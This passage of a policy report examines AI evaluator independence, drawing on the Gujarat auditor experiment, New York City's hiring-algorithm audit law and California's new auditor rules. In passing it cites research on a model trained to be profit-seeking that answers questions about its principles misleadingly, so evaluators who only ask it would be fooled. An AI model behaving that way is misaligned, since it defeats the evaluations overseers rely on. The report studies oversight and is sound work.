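Whoever funds an evaluator can usually withdraw the funding. The most direct arrangement is a fee from the developer. Irregular, for example, sells red-teaming, model evaluations and audits to frontier developers and governments. Three of its employees helped write *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose recommendations include protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies. The paper discloses that this recommendation could expand the market for Irregular's services. The disclosure helps readers judge the advice, but it doesn't stop a developer who is unhappy with one evaluator from hiring another. The Gujarat experiment on auditors' pay, which has its own section below, is a reason to take that problem seriously.

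Many groups combine several sources of support. Geodesic Research, the research group behind *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), has support from Coefficient Giving. It also used a British computing cluster through the UK AI Security Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave it credits to use their models. An evaluator could finance itself in much the same way, and each source would bring a different pressure.

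| Source of support | What the evaluator could lose | What it might therefore avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from a developer | The next contract | Harsh findings about that client |
| An industry-backed fund | The next grant | Findings that embarrass the whole industry |
| Philanthropy | The next grant | Work outside the donor's interests |
| Government grants | The next grant or payment | Findings that ministers dislike |
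| Free access or credits | The ability to run tests | Harsh findings about the model's owner |

Pooling money weakens any one company's hold over an evaluator. An evaluator that gets $2 million a year in fees from one developer loses all of it if that developer leaves after a critical report. If ten developers instead pay equally into a fund that gives the evaluator the same amount, and one leaves over the report, the evaluator loses $200,000, provided the fund spreads the cut evenly. Pooling does not protect the evaluator if the report angers all ten.

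It also depends on who allocates the pool. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI promised its contribution to the Alignment Project would not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects. But the first round's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could keep that promise and still favour some projects over others. This is less of a worry for the first 60 grants, because the institute had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI joined, and OpenAI described its money as allowing more of the vetted projects to go ahead.

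Philanthropic funding makes an evaluator less dependent on its clients but more dependent on its donors. Coefficient Giving helped to pay for both of the midtraining papers, and under its old name it was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. If many evaluators rely on the same donor, they could all be weakened at once if that donor changes its mind. A government has no model to sell, but its officials can have their own reasons to keep findings from the public, as the White House showed when it told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews.

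Free access is harder to replace than cash. An evaluator with enough money can pay the normal price to test a model already on sale, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. The source of an evaluator's income therefore matters less than whether anyone can cut off its money or access after seeing a result. A three-year grant with a fixed budget and access terms agreed in advance would leave an evaluator fairly independent even if a developer paid part of the cost, whereas a philanthropic grant that came up for renewal every month could make it timid.

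### Safety conditions on money for developers

A government that gives a developer computing power, a subsidy or an investment could require safety work in return. The Alignment Project comes close to this with its grant to LawZero, a non-profit building a system it calls Scientist AI. One component of the planned system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The purpose of the grant is safety, and the fund checks the work through its usual milestones and final report. Companies could also seek private investment through the project in exchange for a share of the business, which may bring in an investor interested mainly in profit.

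Money for a frontier developer would more likely be meant for something else, with safety as a side condition. The Alignment Project's practice of paying in stages would work for that kind of funding too. Suppose a government promised a company computing time worth £100 million in ten equal instalments, and released each one only after an auditor confirmed that the company had run certain tests. A company that broke the terms halfway through would lose £50 million. If the government handed over everything at the start, it would have to go to court to get any of it back.

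Funders don't always use their power to require independent evaluation. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that about a dozen institutions control most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI in development work. It identifies none that makes such evaluation a binding condition of funding. That money supports the use of AI in poorer countries, not the training of frontier models, but in either setting a funder may be reluctant to insist on an evaluation because it might have to publish proof that it backed a failure. The paper nevertheless argues that philanthropies are the best placed to begin, because nobody else with power over these systems has a duty to scrutinise them.

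### Small grants beside large budgets

These sums are small compared with what the developers spend and earn. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million. In the month the fund reached that total, Anthropic reported sales running at $14 billion a year, or about $38 million a day. The fund is smaller than one day of those sales, so it is too small to influence such a company by outspending it.

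Open Philanthropy paid for around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project's total is about three times that. Transformer discloses in the article that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

Its defenders can also argue that grants matter most for work that no customer would pay for. A developer has commercial reasons to make its model follow instructions, since customers notice when it doesn't. It has much less reason to pay outsiders to show that a popular training method is fragile, or to develop theory that becomes useful only if today's methods fail. OpenAI made a related argument when it called for supporting research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working at larger scale.

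The argument holds only if the grant pays for work that would not have happened anyway. If 40 of the 60 projects would have gone ahead with other money, the fund added only 20, and the cost of each rises from £450,000 to £1.35 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* states that its smaller Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 a project, asks for research that would not otherwise occur. The Alignment Project asked applicants to justify their need for money, but its five criteria did not include whether the work would happen without the grant.

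Small grants also can't buy some of the information that outside researchers need. Baines and colleagues showed that midtraining failed in their experiments, on models of up to 110 billion parameters, but only the companies can reveal whether their own methods have the same weakness. Another £1 million would pay for more experiments but wouldn't answer that question.

Continuity of funding may matter as much as its size. In February 2026 the institute said applications for a second round would open that summer. By August it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Most Alignment Project grants were meant to last between six months and two years, which is a short time for an economist or a mathematician to become established in a new field. Researchers who can't count on another round have good reason to stay active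 in their original field.

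## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

Many AI evaluators depend on the developers they assess for fees or access. The strongest experimental evidence on whether such ties distort an auditor's findings comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of the plants they studied, then measured the pollution again to see which auditors had told the truth.

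### The market for a clean report

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996, after farmers sued over factory waste in an irrigation canal. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The firm measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimneys and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

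The system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. It could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit report, or cut off its water and electricity.

The low prices suggested that auditors were skipping much of the work. Plants that disclosed what they paid had spent an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, an auditor could hardly afford to take all the samples.

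The board thought the audit reports were too unreliable to use. Manufacturers asked the court to abolish the audits because the board ignored the reports. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a Harvard Kennedy School (2016) teaching case.

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

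Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would check.

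In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

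### False readings and cleaner plants

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just within the legal limit. The limit for particulate matter (fine solids in chimney smoke) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings that were within the limit but no more than 25 per cent below it.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 73% | 19% |
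| **New system** | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors also reported too few very clean plants. A corrupt auditor has no reason to make a clean plant look worse, so this suggests that some auditors wrote down a plausible number without measuring anything.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting remained, judging by the 39 per cent in the table.

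In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm with itself and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The result therefore isn't explained by better auditors choosing to join the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the overall fall at 28 per cent, but the journal article gives it in standard deviations.

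The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before. They estimate that the reform brought benefits of $7,300 per plant and cost $1,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

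### The auditor's inequality

An auditor that finds a breach can report it or hide it. Let *L* be the business it expects to lose by reporting the breach, *b* the chance of a back-check, and *F* the penalty if a back-check exposes a false report. The auditor does better by reporting the breach when

*L* < *bF*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor under the old system expects that honestly reporting a breach would cost it 80,000 rupees in future fees from this plant and others that want a lenient auditor. The chance of a back-check is 2 per cent, and being struck off would cost the auditor 300,000 rupees. The expected penalty for lying is then only 6,000 rupees, so the auditor hides the breach.

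Random assignment and pooled payment reduce *L*, because the plant can no longer dismiss the auditor or withhold its fee. Suppose *L* falls only to 10,000, because the auditor may also work for plants outside the scheme and want a reputation for leniency among them. If nothing else changes, the auditor still lies, because 10,000 is more than 6,000.

Back-checks raise *b*. If *b* is 20 per cent, the expected penalty is 60,000 rupees, which is still too low to make the auditor tell the truth if *L* is 80,000. But if *L* has also fallen to 10,000, the auditor tells the truth, and the plant would have to offer a bribe of more than 50,000 rupees to change the auditor's mind.

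The higher fee and the bonus both raise *F*. An auditor loses more by being struck off when its audits pay well, so the higher fee might raise *F* from 300,000 to 400,000 rupees. With the bonus, an auditor with ten plants would lose another 175,000 if it dropped from the most accurate half of auditors to the least accurate quarter. That brings *F* to 575,000 and the expected penalty to 115,000.

The fee also had to pay for the measurements. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average. An average auditor that had previously measured nothing therefore gained little from the higher fee.

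Back-checks are a stronger threat to an auditor that lies often. If the colleges back-check one reading in five, an auditor that falsifies one reading has a 20 per cent chance of having it checked. If it falsifies ten, the chance that at least one is checked rises to about 89 per cent.

### Why the trial cannot single out one reform

Every plant under the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, pooled payment at a higher fee, and back-checks at the same time, so the trial can show that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. The 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The researchers also expected some parts to fail alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with a fixed fee.

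When the bonus began a year later, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise it, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped, because auditors under the old system reported more accurately when the colleges had recently checked one of their plants.

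Evidence on random assignment without Gujarat's back-checks or bonus comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the professional auditors of their towns' budgets. From 2012, the government assigned auditors by lot as existing terms expired. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that were still waiting. Budget surpluses rose by 8 per cent and debt repayments by 9 per cent. Under the old rules, 57 per cent of auditors had been reappointed for a second term. The improvement was larger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and could still have been reappointed.

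The Italian reform also brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, and in small towns the newcomers accounted for most of the improvement. But larger towns had to use experienced auditors, and their finances improved too, so random assignment can help even when the pool of auditors stays the same.

Gujarat kept only part of the package. In 2015 the board began to assign auditors at random across the state and to fix their fees. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by an organisation that helped to fund the trial, found that the board had still not introduced on-site back-checks. Officials examined the auditors' reports instead. In the invented example, random assignment and fixed fees reduce *L* to 10,000 and may raise *F* to 400,000, but *b* stays at 2 per cent. The expected penalty is then 8,000 rupees, which is less than *L*, so the auditor still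 lies.

A national scheme followed in August 2025, when India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and let the government bar dishonest ones. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines.

### What carries over to AI

The case for letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor carries over best to AI, because it doesn't depend on having a reliable instrument. Vannutelli points out that Gujarat's audit reports were easy to back-check, whereas Italy's municipal auditors also advised on budgets throughout a three-year term. Auditing a frontier developer's controls takes a similar amount of judgement to the Italian auditors' work, and the Italian results suggest that independent appointment can help there.

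*Outsider Oversight* (2022) applies the Gujarat trial to AI and concludes that companies should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors. It says the government funded the pool that paid the trial's auditors, but the researchers raised that money. Under Gujarat's permanent scheme, the plants again pay for their audits, at a fixed rate. Developers could likewise fund their own audits if an outside body chose the auditor and set the fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that payment should not depend on the result. A flat fee meets that condition only if the auditor doesn't need the developer's goodwill to win its next job.

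That is hard to arrange for AI because there are so few competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it needed. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that the pool of technical experts is small and that many of them own shares in frontier companies. Excluding everyone who owns shares could leave too few auditors, but including them without safeguards would create conflicts of interest.

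Suppose three firms are qualified to audit a developer, and all three also hope to sell it red-teaming. Choosing one at random doesn't reduce *L* much, because the chosen firm could still lose the red-teaming work if its audit is harsh. A ban on selling other services to the same developer would help, as would a fixed term of several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn how a client works, which seems to be true of frontier AI.

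Back-checks carry over to AI only in part. In Gujarat, anyone with the right equipment and access to the chimney could repeat a reading. The closest equivalent in AI is a fixed test on a fixed version of a model. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 97 per cent of a set of dangerous requests, another evaluator can repeat the test, provided the developer has kept that version and gives access to it. If the developer has kept reliable access records, others can also check an auditor's claim about who could copy the model weights on a given day.

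Measuring how a model would behave in untested situations is much harder. If two honest evaluators tested the profit-seeking model from Baines and colleagues' midtraining experiments only by asking about its principles, they would agree with each other and both be wrong. A back-check can expose an auditor that misreports a measurement, but it can't correct for a bad test.

AI also has fewer audits to check, so at Gujarat's rate an auditor that falsified two reports in a year would face only a 36 per cent chance of a back-check on either report. But there are so few frontier developers that a funder could afford to repeat at least the simpler tests in every audit. The second evaluator should not compete with the auditor for clients. Gujarat used engineering colleges licensed to audit a different class of plant, and in AI a government testing institute could do the job if it had access to the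 models.

The biggest difference is the regulator. Gujarat's plants had to submit to audits, and in the year before the trial the board had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. It punished the worst offenders most severely, issuing a closure warning or disconnecting the plant in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant was at over ten times the limit. The fall in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

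The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. In preliminary results from their 3ie report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), increasing inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. They attribute this to inspections still being several steps away from any punishment.

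Frontier developers in the United States don't face a regulator with comparable powers, and the White House accord sends the auditor's findings to a committee of the company's own board. Independent appointment, flat fees and back-checks could make those findings more accurate, but a developer might still read about a serious flaw and release the model anyway. The Gujarat results give little reason to expect the developer to hold the model back unless someone outside the company sees the report and can penalize the company for the release, for example a large customer that would cancel its contract.

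## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City, like Gujarat, makes audits compulsory, in this case for software that employers use to screen job applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement is far weaker than in Gujarat, where the pollution regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. New York's auditors need no licence, and the city mostly waits for complaints. Hiring tools pose different risks from frontier models, so the case is mainly useful for learning how to write and enforce an audit requirement.

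### What the law asks of employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Each violation can cost $500 to $1,500 a day. Employment agencies have the same duties. Vendors have none, although most employers lease their tools from them.

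The law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a software score counts for 40 per cent of an employer's decision and an interview for 60 per cent, the law doesn't apply. It would apply if another employer gave the same software's score 40 per cent but split the rest equally between an interview and a written test, because the score would then be the largest factor. Applicants can't see these weights.

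Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that civil society groups often wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and it remained in the final rules.

### What a bias audit computes

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of the group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get its impact ratio. The figures below are invented.

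| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. In the example, the ratio is 0.86 for women compared with men and 0.84 for Black applicants compared with white applicants. The problem appears only when the auditor looks at Black women separately, which is why the city also requires figures for combinations of sex and race. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

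Missing data can change the result. If another 30 applicants had left the question about sex blank, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's true ratio would be 0.78 instead of 0.86. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) allowed for applicants with missing demographic data and found that many tools' ratios could fall below four-fifths. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted a fifth of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

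The law sets no minimum result that a tool must achieve. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the agency's guidance for employers, confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law relies on applicants and the public to react to the published results.

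### Who may audit, and what auditors say about it

The same guidance defines an independent auditor as someone who exercises objective and impartial judgement. It excludes anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a significant financial interest in either company. Auditors need no approval, and the city keeps no list of approved ones. The city defines independence, which the White House accord does not, but it leaves the employer to choose the auditor and judge whether the auditor is competent.

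Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023, after inviting 42. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some believed an auditor could also advise a client on how to fix its tool, while others thought advising would end the auditor's independence. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent, although the city's guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer.

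Auditors often found it harder to get the data than to do the calculations. The employer is legally responsible for having the audit done, but the vendor may hold the data and has no duty to share it. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and said it had to be aggressive to get what it needed for the audit. Others ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers.

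Clients resisted too. One auditor compared their reaction to the stages of grief, starting with a claim that they must have supplied the wrong data. Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because roughly half the national population is. The city forbids audits based on such inferred data.

The rules also leave room for an auditor to help a client cheat. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said that their own firm would never do so. Auditors have a commercial reason to vouch for their own firms and less reason to volunteer that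 cheating would be easy, so the claim that it would be easy is more credible. Unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, the interviews can't show how often auditors cheat.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits. They started with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and employers from a pilot search, and removed companies far from New York. They then drew a random sample of 391 from the remaining 511. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites.

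| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs open in the city** | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| **No jobs open in the city** | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5 per cent of the sample had posted an audit, and only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The share with audits may overstate how common they were, because the researchers added the pilot's employers to the pool, and 14 of those had published audits. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

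Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and only some of them involve a breach. They therefore decline to conclude that 373 employers broke the law.

| Possible explanation | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It has decided that its tool is exempt | Only if it is wrong |
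| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Perhaps, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 9 per cent if 200 did. When the researchers and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside the companies could check. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was exempt.

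The researchers propose defining a covered tool by its purpose, so that the law applies to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also propose that employers send their audits to a common repository, which would have saved Gerchick and colleagues hundreds of hours. By November 2024, that team had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

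The law did change what some employers do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters can also be biased and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

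### Why an employer might hide a bad audit

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from employers' published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the researchers began their search.

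The most likely explanation is that employers publish good results and hide bad ones, though the published figures alone can't prove it. A rejected applicant's lawyer or a federal investigator could use a poor ratio as evidence, and the city doesn't protect employers that disclose one. Hiding the audit would cost at most $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more, but their example, a case over software that rejected older applicants, settled for less than that, at $365,000. Still, an employer compares the cost of a lawsuit with the fine it expects, which until recently was close to zero.

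### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among 32 companies whose published bias audits the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had already examined, finding only one problem.

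Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, give the same figures and add that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The figures don't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because the violations were only potential and one company could account for several. The sample came from lists of companies known to have published audits. The city's reviewers therefore missed problems in documents they already had, and the sample could not reveal anything about employers that had published nothing.

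Complaints were an equally poor way to detect noncompliance. When the state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public information line, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Real complaints were very rare, which is unsurprising, since rejected applicants may not know that software played a part in the decision.

These figures give a rough estimate of *p*, the chance of detection in the earlier test of *C* against *B* + *pS*. Suppose an applicant phones about a faulty audit. If a quarter of calls get through and the city recognises one problem in 17, the chance of detection is about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, even the maximum fine of $547,500 has an expected cost of only about $8,000. The true chance may be higher, since people can also complain online and some of the 17 problems may not be breaches, but most faulty audits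 would never prompt a call.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is unconvincing because the agency had found one problem where the state found 17. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified.

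Sources disagree about how far DCWP could go without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement, while Wright and colleagues say that it gives the agency no proactive powers to investigate or demand documents. Both could be right, since officials need no special power to read an audit on a public website but might need one to find out how an employer uses a tool.

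### A larger agency with the same law

DCWP has changed since the review. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450, and in September 2026 the agency announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That month it also reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay, which suggests that large companies now have more to fear from the agency in general.

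The audits themselves show less sign of change. Three city agencies issued a policy statement on enforcing the law against companies that use AI, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither the statement nor the study gives auditors a standard to meet or stops employers from deciding for themselves that their tools are exempt.

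The new analysts could check every published audit fairly quickly, because Gerchick and colleagues found only 44 reports in 16 months. Employers that have published nothing are harder to check, because the city has to find out how much weight a recruiter gives to a score before it can tell whether the employer is breaking the law. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to Local Law 144, he could demand employers' records without waiting for a rejected applicant to suspect that software was involved.

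## California's rules for AI auditors

California has started by regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate the more expert ones as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires developers to be audited, whereas New York City made audits compulsory but let employers decide who was fit to carry them out.

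Both build on SB 53, a disclosure law that took effect in 2026. It requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing its models' risks. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law protects employees who report certain risks, and the Attorney General enforces its civil penalty. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

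*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains the approach behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can verify. The report supports this approach but says California needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The two September laws are an attempt to build one.

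### Who has to register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 makes developers follow their own frameworks, so an audit of the controls in a framework probably counts. A test of whether a model can write malicious software probably doesn't, because it measures the model, not the company's controls. If so, an evaluator could run such tests without registering, but would have to register before checking who can copy the model's weights.

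The definition is wider than in the 2025 draft, which covered only audits that a state statute required, according to a California Assembly analysis. Because SB 53 no longer included an audit requirement, a voluntary audit of a frontier developer's framework would have fallen outside that draft's definition.

To register, an auditor gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that lists the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Registering is easy because the agency does not have to test the auditor's competence first. The agency publishes the information with a warning that it does not endorse the auditor. The law constrains auditors mainly through the duties that apply after they register.

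| Subject | What a registered auditor must do |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Refuse the audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence (a reasonable fee for the audit is allowed) |
| Its own work | Never audit anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client |
| The client's former staff | Keep off the audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject |
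| Job offers | Ensure that nobody on the audit seeks, negotiates or accepts a job with the client while it lasts |
| Competence | Assign a team that has the necessary expertise between them |
| Records | Keep its reports and the evidence behind them for at least ten years |
| Its own employees | Let them report violations, and not retaliate |

The audit report must state its scope, its results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency where appropriate, and whether the client followed its internal safety protocols. It must also list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor signs and dates a statement that it followed the law.

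These rules meet several of Desai's objections to the White House accord, which left "auditor" and "independent" undefined. A firm that helped design a company's controls could no longer certify them, and an auditor who did a narrow audit would have to state its gaps in writing. But the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the client, so rivals and customers may never see it, as was the case under the accord.

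Legislators also weakened one of the rules on auditors' employment. Earlier drafts banned an auditor from joining a client within 12 months of finishing the audit, but the final law bans it only during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the developer right afterwards. Frontier developers and their auditors recruit from the same small group of specialists, so this is a realistic way for a developer to reward leniency without ever mentioning it.

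Enforcement depends on complaints, as it did in New York. The agency may investigate when someone reports a registered auditor. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Attorney General, or it can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. The law sets no fines of its own. Because the public may never see the audit reports, employees of the auditor or its client are best placed to notice a bad audit. This makes the protection for the auditor's employees one of the law's more important clauses.

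A licensed accounting firm that follows its profession's standards automatically satisfies the rules on independence and report contents, and the state's accountancy board investigates it if the agency finds a violation. This avoids duplication, but it may give accounting firms an advantage over small technical evaluators, which have to build their compliance systems from scratch. Registration fees could add to that advantage. The law caps them at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but a flat fee would be a greater burden for a small firm.

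### What designation adds

An IVO is an AI auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest and whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

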